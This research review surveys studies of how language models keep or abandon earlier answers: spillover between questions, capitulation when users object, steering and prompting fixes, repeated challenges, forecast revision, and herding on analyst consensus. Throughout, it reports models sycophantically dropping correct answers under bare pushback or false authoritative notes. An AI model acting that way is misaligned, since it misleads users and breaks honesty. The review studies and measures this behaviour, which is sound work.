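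In most of the models, the inserted word changed the probability of the second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, where the change averaged 71 points and always went in the same direction as the first answer. That model seems mostly to have repeated the inserted word.

This is spillover to a different question, not persistence. A model that has called chess a sport has no earlier answer to hold on to about whether chess is dangerous. Some spillover is also reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Armstrong's questions come without right answers or any standard for how large the shift should be, so we can't tell from the results whether the models shifted too much.

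They do show where the effect comes from. As a model processes a word, each of its layers reads and updates a long list of numbers. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list produced after "No" from the list produced after "Yes". The difference can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more a "Yes" to one tended to raise the chance of a "Yes" to the other.

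The directions for different questions also had a common part, even when the topics were unrelated. Armstrong removed this common direction by fixing the model's position along it at the average for ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the spillover in any model. Removing a random direction instead usually made little difference.

Training changed how the models responded to this direction. Three of the 22 were base models, which Armstrong compared with instruction-tuned versions of the same models:

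| | Pairs where "Yes" encourages "Yes": base | Tuned | Questions that respond in reverse: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |

The base models mostly carried their first answer over to the second question, while the tuned models were about as likely to move away from it as to keep it. Since the base models hadn't been through approval training, human raters can't have created this tendency in them. Three pairs of models are too few to say much about how tuning changes it, and even different versions of one model can vary. In a later release of the tuned Qwen3-4B, pushing the model toward its "Yes" state made a "Yes" answer less likely for 96% of the questions.

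In that release, even the instructions at the start of the conversation could reverse the effect. An earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely in 81% of the pairs when the instructions were to be a helpful assistant, but in only 12% when they were to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. This is hard to describe as a fixed wish to be consistent.

Removing the common direction everywhere can damage a model. Armstrong measured the damage by perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 tuned models, but in Gemma-2-27B it rose to 15 times its original level, and that model's score on an exam covering many subjects fell by 23 percentage points. Most of the harm came from changing the first token of the input (a word or piece of a word), where many models concentrate their attention. When Armstrong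 left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

Even with the first token left alone, the procedure reversed 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's on single questions, where there was no earlier answer to defend. The direction must therefore also carry part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no. Armstrong advises against using the procedure in practice without testing it on the task at hand, and didn't measure its effect on tasks where a model should be consistent.

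### Innocent reasons to repeat an answer

An earlier answer can be good evidence because it can reflect reasoning that the model no longer has access to. Suppose a model now thinks there is a 60% chance that A is right, but the conversation shows that it chose A earlier, after careful reasoning of a kind that is right 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should rise to about 89%, or somewhat less if its present view and its earlier reasoning share mistakes.

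This can't justify what Gemma 3 12B did with the latitudes. It had answered with a letter and no reasoning, and its confidence already reflected the information it had about the city. Seeing the letter again added no information, so the extra 0.21 was a mistake. The case is less clear for o1-preview, because its visible answer came from reasoning that the second prompt didn't include. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence, so they couldn't compare it with a Bayesian's.

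Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models treat a visible earlier answer as a substitute for the evidence behind it, as people sometimes do with their own choices. On that view, models apply an often sensible habit where it isn't sensible. The results in *Who Flips?* fit this explanation well. A model that relies on its own earlier reasoning would do so even when that reasoning supports a different answer, which we wouldn't expect if it were only defending its last answer.

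It's also possible that the model is simply continuing a text plausibly. In the books and conversations that models learn from, a person who has just picked A usually keeps speaking as if they believe A. A system that predicts text well will reproduce this, with no stake in having been right. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with another model's answer can't rule this out, because readers expect speakers to agree with their own earlier statements but not with other people's, so a good predictor should treat the two differently.

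In some cases, a model is right to continue the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes models that were told to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". When researchers later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options, because the model had never settled on one. When researchers instead let the model pick an option and wrote the pick into the conversation, its later answers matched it about 99% of the time. Because the pick was arbitrary, a later answer could be correct only by matching the written record.

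Models can also fail by copying a pattern in their earlier replies, even when those replies contain no opinion to defend. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered a series of questions about a video, and researchers replaced their earlier replies with "Noted." This helped four of six models, including GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on the final question rose by 6.9 percentage points. But Kimi-VL-A3B gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions.

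When the researchers planted wrong answers as the earlier replies, all six models became less accurate, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the earlier replies made final answers depend more on the video in all seven models that took this test. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar drift in Qwen3-8B when the facts of a problem arrive over several messages. Even after it has all the facts, the model can still be drawn toward a wrong answer it gave earlier. Blocking its access to its earlier answers helped mainly in those cases. So models can persist in their mistakes and give users worse answers even if they aren't defending a reputation.

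The same explanation may cover behavior that looks more like human psychology. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated view of him then moved toward the essay's position. The shift was much larger when the prompt appeared to let GPT-4o choose which essay to write. Psychologists attribute a similar pattern in people to cognitive dissonance. But an essay written by choice is better evidence of its author's opinions than an assigned one, so a system that predicts what the author will say next should give it more weight.

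None of these explanations involves wanting to look skilled. Falk and Zimmermann found evidence of that motive in their letter-counting task, where people became more consistent when an employer was choosing between them. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Armstrong varied whether anyone was judging the model's ability. Even if a model did become more consistent when judged, it might only be imitating people in its training data who were trying to impress an employer.

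## When models give up earlier answers under challenge

A language model that keeps its answer when nobody objects may drop it as soon as a user does. This isn't always a mistake, since the user may be right or the model may find an error on rechecking. The model might also have changed its answer without any objection, because it can answer the same question differently on different tries. A change counts as capitulation only if it goes beyond what the evidence warrants.

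### Correction, capitulation and chance

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "unsupported yielding" as giving up a right answer when the user has offered no new information, and "rational updating" as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Many experiments test neither, because they challenge wrong answers without offering evidence. A model that corrects its answer in these experiments does so without new information from the user.

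In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) control for chance changes by replaying a conversation with and without the user's objection and comparing how often the model changes its answer. If it changes 30% of its answers with the objection and 10% without, the objection accounts for 20 percentage points. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

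A model's first answer may also differ from its usual one. Suppose a model answers A in 18 of 20 tries, but the conversation starts with B. If it switches to A after an objection, it may just be returning to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang started conversations with a model's less common answer. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion raised the rate of switching back by 32 to 77 percentage points. The wording of the objection made little difference.

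A test can also miss capitulation if it looks only at a model's most likely reply. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model which gives way in 20% of tries will still hold firm in that reply, so they sampled 20 replies to each challenge.

### What "Are you sure?" tells the model

Let *p* be the model's confidence in its answer and *q* the probability it gives to the best alternative. If users are *L* times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, Bayes' rule says that the model should switch only if

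*L* > *p*/*q*.

Suppose a model gives the four options in a question probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. If *L* is 2, a challenge should lower its confidence in its first answer from 0.60 to 0.43, but the best alternative rises only to 0.29, so the model should keep its answer. A bare challenge raises the probability of every alternative by the same factor, so it rarely justifies choosing a particular one.

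In most experiments *L* is 1, because a scripted objection follows every answer, right or wrong. Nothing in the conversation indicates this to the model, and real objections are often informative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise their replies with and without the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 53% with it and 26% without.

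These figures don't show that a bare "Are you sure?" helps much. Many of the users said what was wrong, and the researchers kept only about half of the feedback, the part that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. They also defined success as addressing the feedback, which favors a model that can read that feedback.

### From the early findings to current models

Research on changed answers grew out of work on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Tran (2026) recounts the early results in *Not One Belief*. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants. Xie and colleagues, in "Ask Again, Then Fail", found that models wavered after skeptical or misleading follow-up questions even when their first answers were right. Also in 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten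 models on seven tasks in the FlipFlop experiment. The models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "Are you sure?" and lost 17% in accuracy on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

Current models vary much more than those averages suggest. Huang and Zhang tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short stories in which the model had to judge whether an action was wrong. In some conversations the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict. In others the user mildly disputed the answer without offering a verdict. The table shows how many more answers four of the models changed because of the objection:

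| Increase in changed answers, percentage points | User states the opposite verdict | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers in either case. Across the models, resistance to an opposing opinion barely predicted resistance to a bare dispute.

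The effect of objections was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated verdicts were split than on stories where they all agreed. Some of this difference is sensible, since a less certain model has more reason to switch. But even on stories where all 21 of its earlier verdicts agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 switched 17.5 points more often when the user stated the opposite view. The stories have no agreed right answers, so these results can't show whether switching made the verdicts better or worse.

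### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

For questions with known answers, researchers can count the damage and the repairs separately. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right, and then tried different follow-up messages:

| User's follow-up | Right answers lost, out of 119 | Wrong answers repaired, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
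| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

After the bare objection, the model lost 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. (Some of the ten losses in the last row are probably scoring errors, which Tran found to be common with a similar message.) *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two even smaller models, which lost 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

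Lee got a very different result by giving models more tokens to reason with. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens after a challenge, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Luck can't explain that many corrections, because the questions had four options, and a model that replaced every wrong answer with another option at random would correct only a third of them.

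The kind of question probably matters as well. A model can often work out the answer to an exam question with more thought, but it can't work out a trivia fact it never learned. Lee's models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they still gave up some answers for no good reason. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it was at least 90% confident in.

A model may apologize without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another small open model, opened 80% of its full replies by conceding to the user but dropped only 19.7% of its right answers.

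Huang and Zhang found both correction and capitulation among larger models on arithmetic problems. When a user mildly disputed its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. Under most of the polite objections, it showed new calculations in at least 70% of its replies, compared with 15% without an objection. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view, it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

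Models are much more likely to give way to an objection when it names an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a test that had found more sycophancy when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. The early objections always named an answer, but some of the later ones didn't. Adding a named answer to the later objections made models follow the user 14 to 50 points more often. Once both versions named one, models gave way more after answering than before in three of five tests. A bias toward their own earlier answers would have made them give way less after answering, so in these small models the user's suggestion must often have outweighed that bias. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to opposing advice.

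### Defending surer answers more often

A model that often changes its answers may still choose sensibly which ones to change. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models. After the model answered a question, the user challenged it with a phrase such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." The researchers counted the model as sticking to its answer if it repeated that answer, and as deferring otherwise.

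They measured confidence separately by asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Then they sorted the answers into ten equal groups, from least to most confident, and plotted the share that the model stuck to in each group. The score is the rank correlation between confidence and sticking. If no groups tie, it is

1 − Σ*d*²/165,

where *d* is the difference between a group's rank in confidence and its rank in sticking. The score is +1 if the model sticks more often in every surer group and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. If just two neighboring groups swap places, it is 0.988.

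The score depends only on the order, so it doesn't measure how often the model defers. A model that sticks to 5% of its least confident answers and 14% of its most confident ones, rising by one point per group, gets a perfect +1 even though it gives up most of its answers. A model that rises from 50% to 95% gets the same score. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* argues that how much a model should defer may depend on the task and on what users want, but that it should never defer more on the answers it is surer of.

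| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.589 | 0.397 |
| Short factual questions | 0.758 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.903 | 0.758 | −0.168 | 0.407 |
| School mathematics | 0.821 | 0.891 | 0.573 | 0.705 |
| Average | 0.836 | 0.879 | 0.436 | 0.563 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative score in science is only weak evidence that it defended the answers it was more confident in less, because with ten groups a score has to be beyond about ±0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. How often it changed its answers is more worrying. It got 73% of the science questions right, but kept only 39.5% of its right answers and 42.9% of its wrong ones. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, its accuracy would have fallen to 44%.

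A model can also score well without being good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, yet it kept right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average gap of the seven models, at 34 points, but much of it came from school mathematics, where it made few mistakes and gave up all of its wrong answers.

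The score also depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence. For the three open models, Pal and colleagues also measured it as the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with the original answer. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.636 by this measure and −0.891 by the "true or false" measure. A low score may therefore reflect the confidence measure more than the model. For the closed models, Pal and colleagues had only the "true or false" measure.

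Stronger wording didn't consistently make the open models defer more, although all three kept relatively few of their answers when the user flatly said the answers were incorrect. In contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which used eleven wordings, found that models agreed with the user more when the challenges were more aggressive.

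### Prompting and steering

Pal and colleagues then tried to improve the open models' scores by adding an instruction to the prompt. Each cell gives the average score by the sampling measure, followed by the score by the "true or false" measure:

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.42 |
| Stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.48 |
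| State your confidence | 0.77 / −0.09 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.67 |
| Answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning | 0.66 / −0.07 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.62 |

Asking for a stated confidence helped all three models by the sampling measure, but only Mistral by the other measure. For Gemma, an instruction to answer briefly worked about as well as one about confidence, so it isn't clear that the improvement came from paying more attention to confidence.

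The researchers also tried *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. They averaged the activations from replies in which the model stuck to its answer, subtracted the average from replies in which it changed, and added a multiple of the difference during later replies. On the science questions, this raised Mistral's score from −0.467 to 0.455 and Llama's from 0.224 to 0.564. These gains may be overstated, because the final scores included the 30% of questions that the researchers had used to choose the best settings.

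A model that gives up fewer answers under challenge isn't necessarily more accurate. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers, the model stopped giving up right ones (from 6.1% to none) but also almost stopped correcting wrong ones (from 13.8% to 1.5%), and its accuracy stayed the same. Lee tested this only with replies that left no room for reasoning, which may make it harder to preserve right answers without also preserving wrong ones.

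### Repeated challenges

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated the same challenge nine times. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and "Are you sure?" lowered it from 31.6% to 26.8%. When they repeated only the question to Gemini 1.5 Flash, its accuracy changed by less than three points, so the challenges caused most of the decline in the challenged conversations.

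They modeled these conversations by assuming that a model drops a fixed share *k* of its right answers at each turn and corrects a fixed share *c* of its wrong ones. Accuracy then settles at *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is also Lee's break-even threshold. They projected that repeatedly asking Gemini 1.5 Flash "Are you sure?" would eventually lower its accuracy from 41.4% to 25.8%, which would mean *k* was almost three times *c*. This projection is a long extrapolation, since accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the nine turns they ran.

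More capable models have held up better, with some exceptions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, took each model's right answers to 700 factual questions and challenged them eight times in different ways, in random order. The shares in the middle column follow from their counts:

| Model | Right answers dropped at least once | Average accuracy during the challenges |
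|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 52% | 86.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems far less likely to give up its answers here than on Pal and colleagues' science questions, where it abandoned most of its right answers after one challenge. The science questions were harder for it and the wording was different, so neither result shows how the model behaves in general.

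When the nine models in this experiment dropped an answer, they usually did so early. In roughly nine out of ten of these conversations, the first change came before the last two challenges. In about half, the model stayed wrong for at least two turns and then returned to the right answer. Checking only the last reply would miss these lapses, and a test that stopped after the first few challenges would miss the recoveries. Claude 4.5 often went back and forth between right and wrong answers, switching at least three times in each of 94 conversations.

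How a model responds to one challenge may not predict how it responds to the next. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super gave way at the first challenge in 23.6% of cases, the lowest rate among four models, but it got worse most often at the second. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered in about half of the cases.

### An expert who says only that the answer is wrong

If a user really is an expert and objects to 90% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones, an objection should lower the model's confidence in its answer from 0.80 to 0.31. If there are only two possible answers, the model should switch. If there are four, and the rest of its confidence is spread evenly over the other three, each alternative rises only to 0.23, so the original answer is probably wrong but still the most likely of the four. A model that must choose should therefore repeat its answer,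 and an experiment that recorded only the choice would count this as sticking. It would be more useful for the model to admit its doubt and ask the expert for a reason.

The model usually can't check whether the user is an expert. If only 30% of people who claim expertise have it, and the rest object to right and wrong answers equally often, a claimed expert's objection should lower the model's confidence only from 0.80 to 0.71. A modest drop in confidence is therefore reasonable.

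In Li and colleagues' experiment, most models changed the fewest answers when a user claimed expertise and said only that the reply was inaccurate. The researchers suggest that the claim of expertise makes models skeptical. But they challenged only correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have listened to an expert who was right.

Models defer much more to sources that look reliable. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models changed 45% to 88% of their right answers when a note attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. Unlike Li and colleagues' expert, the note named an answer, which probably explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because models also followed the note more often when it sounded more authoritative.

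A model given a way to express doubt may doubt its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Tran offered Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain on trivia questions after it had repeated its answer once. It abstained on 94% of the wrong answers, but also on 62% of the correct ones.

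## Model forecasts: revision after news and distance from the consensus

It is easier to judge how far a model should revise a forecast after news than how far it should change an answer when a user merely objects. The news contains some information, the change in the forecast can be measured, and the outcome eventually shows which forecast was better. Researchers can therefore use the economists' tests, comparing a model's forecast with its previous one and with the consensus. Some studies of revision find that models move too little, and others find that they move too much.

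### Too little movement after news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts. To find when something might have changed, they looked for new comments on a question, searched for news from the week before each comment, and kept the article closest in meaning to it. This gave them 1,613 question-article pairs.

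Yuan and colleagues tested six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and the other three were ordinary versions from the same families. Each model rated an event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the forecasting question opened, then again as of the day a relevant news item appeared, with that item in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's rating with the change in the community forecast.

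They conclude that the models often move in the right direction but not far enough. The figures on direction are weaker than that suggests. The models matched the crowd's movement (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases, when guessing at random among the three would give 33%. The two larger reasoning models did better when the prompt asked only which way the news should move the forecast:

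| Share of cases that match the crowd's direction | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two ratings, latest news item | 35% | 34% |
| Two ratings, all news items so far | 32% | 30% |
| Two ratings, latest item and the crowd's current forecast | 31% | 31% |
| Direction only, latest news item | 47% | 49% |

The rating scale probably accounts for some of the failures. A change in the crowd's forecast from 60% to 62% counts as a move up, but a scale with ten ratings is too coarse to show it.

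The claim that the models moved too little is also less certain than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues square the difference between the model's change and the crowd's, so their measure doesn't show which change was larger. They also convert the crowd's probabilities to a different scale, on which a rise from 50% to 100% counts as only 0.23. And the crowd's change reflects everything people had learned since the question opened, while the model usually saw one news item, so a smaller change may have been the right response. But models that saw all the items did no better, and the models' ratings were further from the crowd's after the news than before, as they would be if the crowd's forecasts had moved and the models' had changed little.

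Even if the models revised their ratings too little, they weren't defending an earlier answer, because the two ratings came from separate prompts and the second prompt didn't include the first rating. The models were like a forecaster who had forgotten making the first forecast. The result may show that these models use news poorly, but it doesn't show whether they defend their earlier answers.

He and colleagues, who devised the martingale test for language models, come closer to that question because their models had access to their own earlier words. They applied the test to questions from Metaculus and from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, as well as to opinions and reviews of academic papers. A second model read the beginning and end of each piece of reasoning and estimated the probability the first model gave the event at each point. High probabilities tended to rise and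 low ones to fall. Forecasting questions were among the most prone to this drift, and stronger drift was associated with less accurate forecasts.

He and colleagues call this "belief entrenchment". Some of it could come from the way people write, since the second model judged only the text, and written arguments often open cautiously and end firmly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no entrenchment when it applied the same test, along with the test for excess movement, to models searching for the best candidate in biochemical problems. The models discarded most of their initial belief at the first step, and their later updates were better calibrated.

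### Too much movement in a series of numbers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the economists' regression itself. They repeated an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), in which people forecast a random series, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in place of the people. Each number in the series is

*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + a random shock,

where the shocks have a standard deviation of 20 and ρ measures how long they last. If ρ is 0, each number is unrelated to the last, and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, shocks are permanent, and the best forecast is the latest number.

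The model saw 40 past values and predicted the changes over the next two periods. One round later, with a new value in the list, it did so again. Each number therefore got a forecast two periods ahead and another one period ahead, and the difference between them is the revision. These are the error-on-revision coefficients, where negative values mean over-reaction:

| ρ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
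|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.456 | −0.448 | −0.365 | −0.362 | −0.315 | −0.260 |
| Prompt with a warning against extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.344 | −0.286 | −0.224 | −0.155 | −0.150 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.073 | −0.059 | −0.068 | −0.045 | −0.003 | −0.027 |
| Always predicting no change | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Qwen3-32B over-reacted at every value of ρ, and did so most when the latest number was least informative. People in the original experiment showed the same pattern. When ρ was 0, the model's one-period forecasts should always have been 0, but their standard deviation was 18.9, almost as large as that of the series.

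The last row of the table gives the coefficient, −(1 − ρ)/2, for a forecaster who always expects the latest number to stay the same. Such a forecaster also over-reacts most when ρ is 0. Gao and colleagues may have encouraged this habit in the model by asking for changes instead of levels, which they did to imitate how people anchor on the last point of a graph. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because the model still over-reacted when ρ was 1, where predicting no change is correct.

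The prompt contained the series' past values but, as Gao and colleagues describe it, not the model's own past forecasts. Like the Metaculus experiment, this one shows how a model responds to new data when it can't see an earlier answer. A model that could see its previous forecast might change it less, as Kumaran and colleagues' models did with their answers about latitudes. That might improve the forecasts here, since the model was changing them too much.

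Telling the model to be "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. Fine-tuning worked much better. Gao and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the mathematically best forecast, then tested the model on new series. None of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero.

Some bias may remain, since all six estimates are still slightly negative and the margin of error at ρ = 0 runs from about −0.17 to +0.02. The two-period forecasts also remained poor. At ρ = 0, they averaged 6.0 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 12.1. The regression can't detect this because, if the latest forecast is right, nothing known at the time predicts its error, however bad the previous forecast was.

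Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 from the previous twelve months' returns, without names or dates. When last month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was 3.9 points higher, but the actual return was about 0.5 points lower. After fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, the model lowered its forecast by 1.2 points instead. This was the right direction, but more than twice the actual reversal in the test period, 2016 to 2024. Fine-tuning also raised the model's average forecast from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

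Over-reaction also depends on the model. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used graphs of the same kind of random series. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if shocks lasted longer than they did, while larger models from the same companies came close to the true persistence. These models are all old now, and there is no reason to expect the coefficients for Qwen3-32B to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

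### How a forecaster can do both

A forecaster who responds the same way to all news will over-react to some of it and under-react to the rest. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a hypothesis of this kind from Kremer and colleagues (2011), that people who forecast demand over-react when it is stable and under-react when it is unstable.

Suppose weekly sales vary randomly around an underlying level with a standard deviation of 10. If the level never changes and the forecaster has a long record, she should give the latest week almost no weight. If the level shifts randomly each week with a standard deviation of 40, she should move her forecast 94% of the way to the latest figure. A forecaster who always moves halfway will react much too strongly in the first case and too weakly in the second.

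This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-32B adjusted too little to the value of ρ, but it doesn't explain why the model still over-reacted at ρ = 1. It might also help to reconcile the two studies of revision, but they differ in too many other ways to tell, including which models they tested, whether they used words or numbers, and whether they compared the models with a human crowd or with the best possible forecast.

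The names of the tests can also mislead. Suppose a model starts at 70% for events that happen 70% of the time, reasons without learning anything new, and ends at 85%. It has become entrenched in its first opinion by the martingale test, but it has over-reacted by the economists' regression, because it raised its forecasts by 15 points and they ended up 15 points too high. A stubborn forecaster and one who talks themselves into certainty both favor their first opinion, but the stubborn one revises it too little and the other revises it too much.

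### When following the consensus is reasonable

A consensus is evidence, so a model can move toward it without herding. To tell herding from a reasonable update, a researcher needs the model's forecasts with and without the consensus, and the past accuracy of both the model and the consensus.

Suppose a model's own forecasts of earnings per share are typically wrong by 20 cents and the analysts' average by 10 cents, and that the errors are unrelated. The model's squared error is then four times as large, so its own forecast should get a weight of one fifth. If the model's own forecast is $1.50 and the analysts' average is $1.00, the best answer is $1.10. A model that answers $1.02 is herding, and one that answers $1.30 is anti-herding.

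If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, the model does best to copy the analysts' forecast exactly and give its own no weight. Such a correlation is quite plausible, since models and analysts draw on much of the same material. None of the studies below makes this full comparison, so they show how much models follow others but seldom whether that is too much.

### Analysts' forecasts and ratings

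In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to forecast a company's earnings per share for the next quarter. They gave the models the section of the company's quarterly report in which managers discuss the business, the company's financial rankings, and a summary of the analysts' forecasts.

On average, 41.1% of the models' forecasts fell within the range of the individual analysts' forecasts, 35.0% fell below it and 23.9% above. In another version of the task, the models gave an adjustment of up to $3 either way, which the researchers added to the analysts' average, and the share within the range rose to 59.5%. The models had seen this average in both versions, so the increase came from making it the starting point. The second prompt also told them to keep the adjustment close to zero unless they had strong evidence,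 so some of the apparent herding came from following this instruction.

When the models started from the consensus, their average error rose by about $10.80 a share. That can't be typical, because they could adjust the forecast by only $3 from the analysts' average. Much of the increase probably comes from a few cases in which that average was far off or a model ignored the limit. Comparisons with individual analysts, which such cases affect less, show little change. The models' chance of beating the median analyst rose by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be luck, and their chance of beating the best one fell by 7.4 points.

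The original forecasts look more like anti-herding than herding. Even the strongest models beat the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time. An average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than the typical forecast in it, so the models would probably have done better by copying the consensus they had been shown. They departed from it further than their information justified, which meets the definition of anti-herding, though the cause may just be bad forecasting. The models also didn't agree with each other, despite their shared starting point. Their average positions among the analysts ranged from the 37th to the 49th percentile before and from the 30th to the 75th after.

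In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) studied buy and sell ratings using 8,868 analyst reports, each of which states the analyst's rating in its first sentence. The models gave their own rating (bullish, neutral or bearish) after reading the original report, the report without that sentence, or the report with a false rating in its place.

| Share of the model's ratings that match | Analyst's rating, shown | Analyst's rating, removed | False rating, shown |
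|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

Agreement was high even without the rating, because the rest of the report argues for it and 72% of the ratings were bullish. The false ratings show the rating's influence more clearly. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, so it would have matched a false rating on its own at most that often. The false rating therefore changed its answer in at least 21% of cases. By the same reasoning, Mistral-7B followed the false rating in at least 39% of cases, while Gemma-7B may not have followed it at all.

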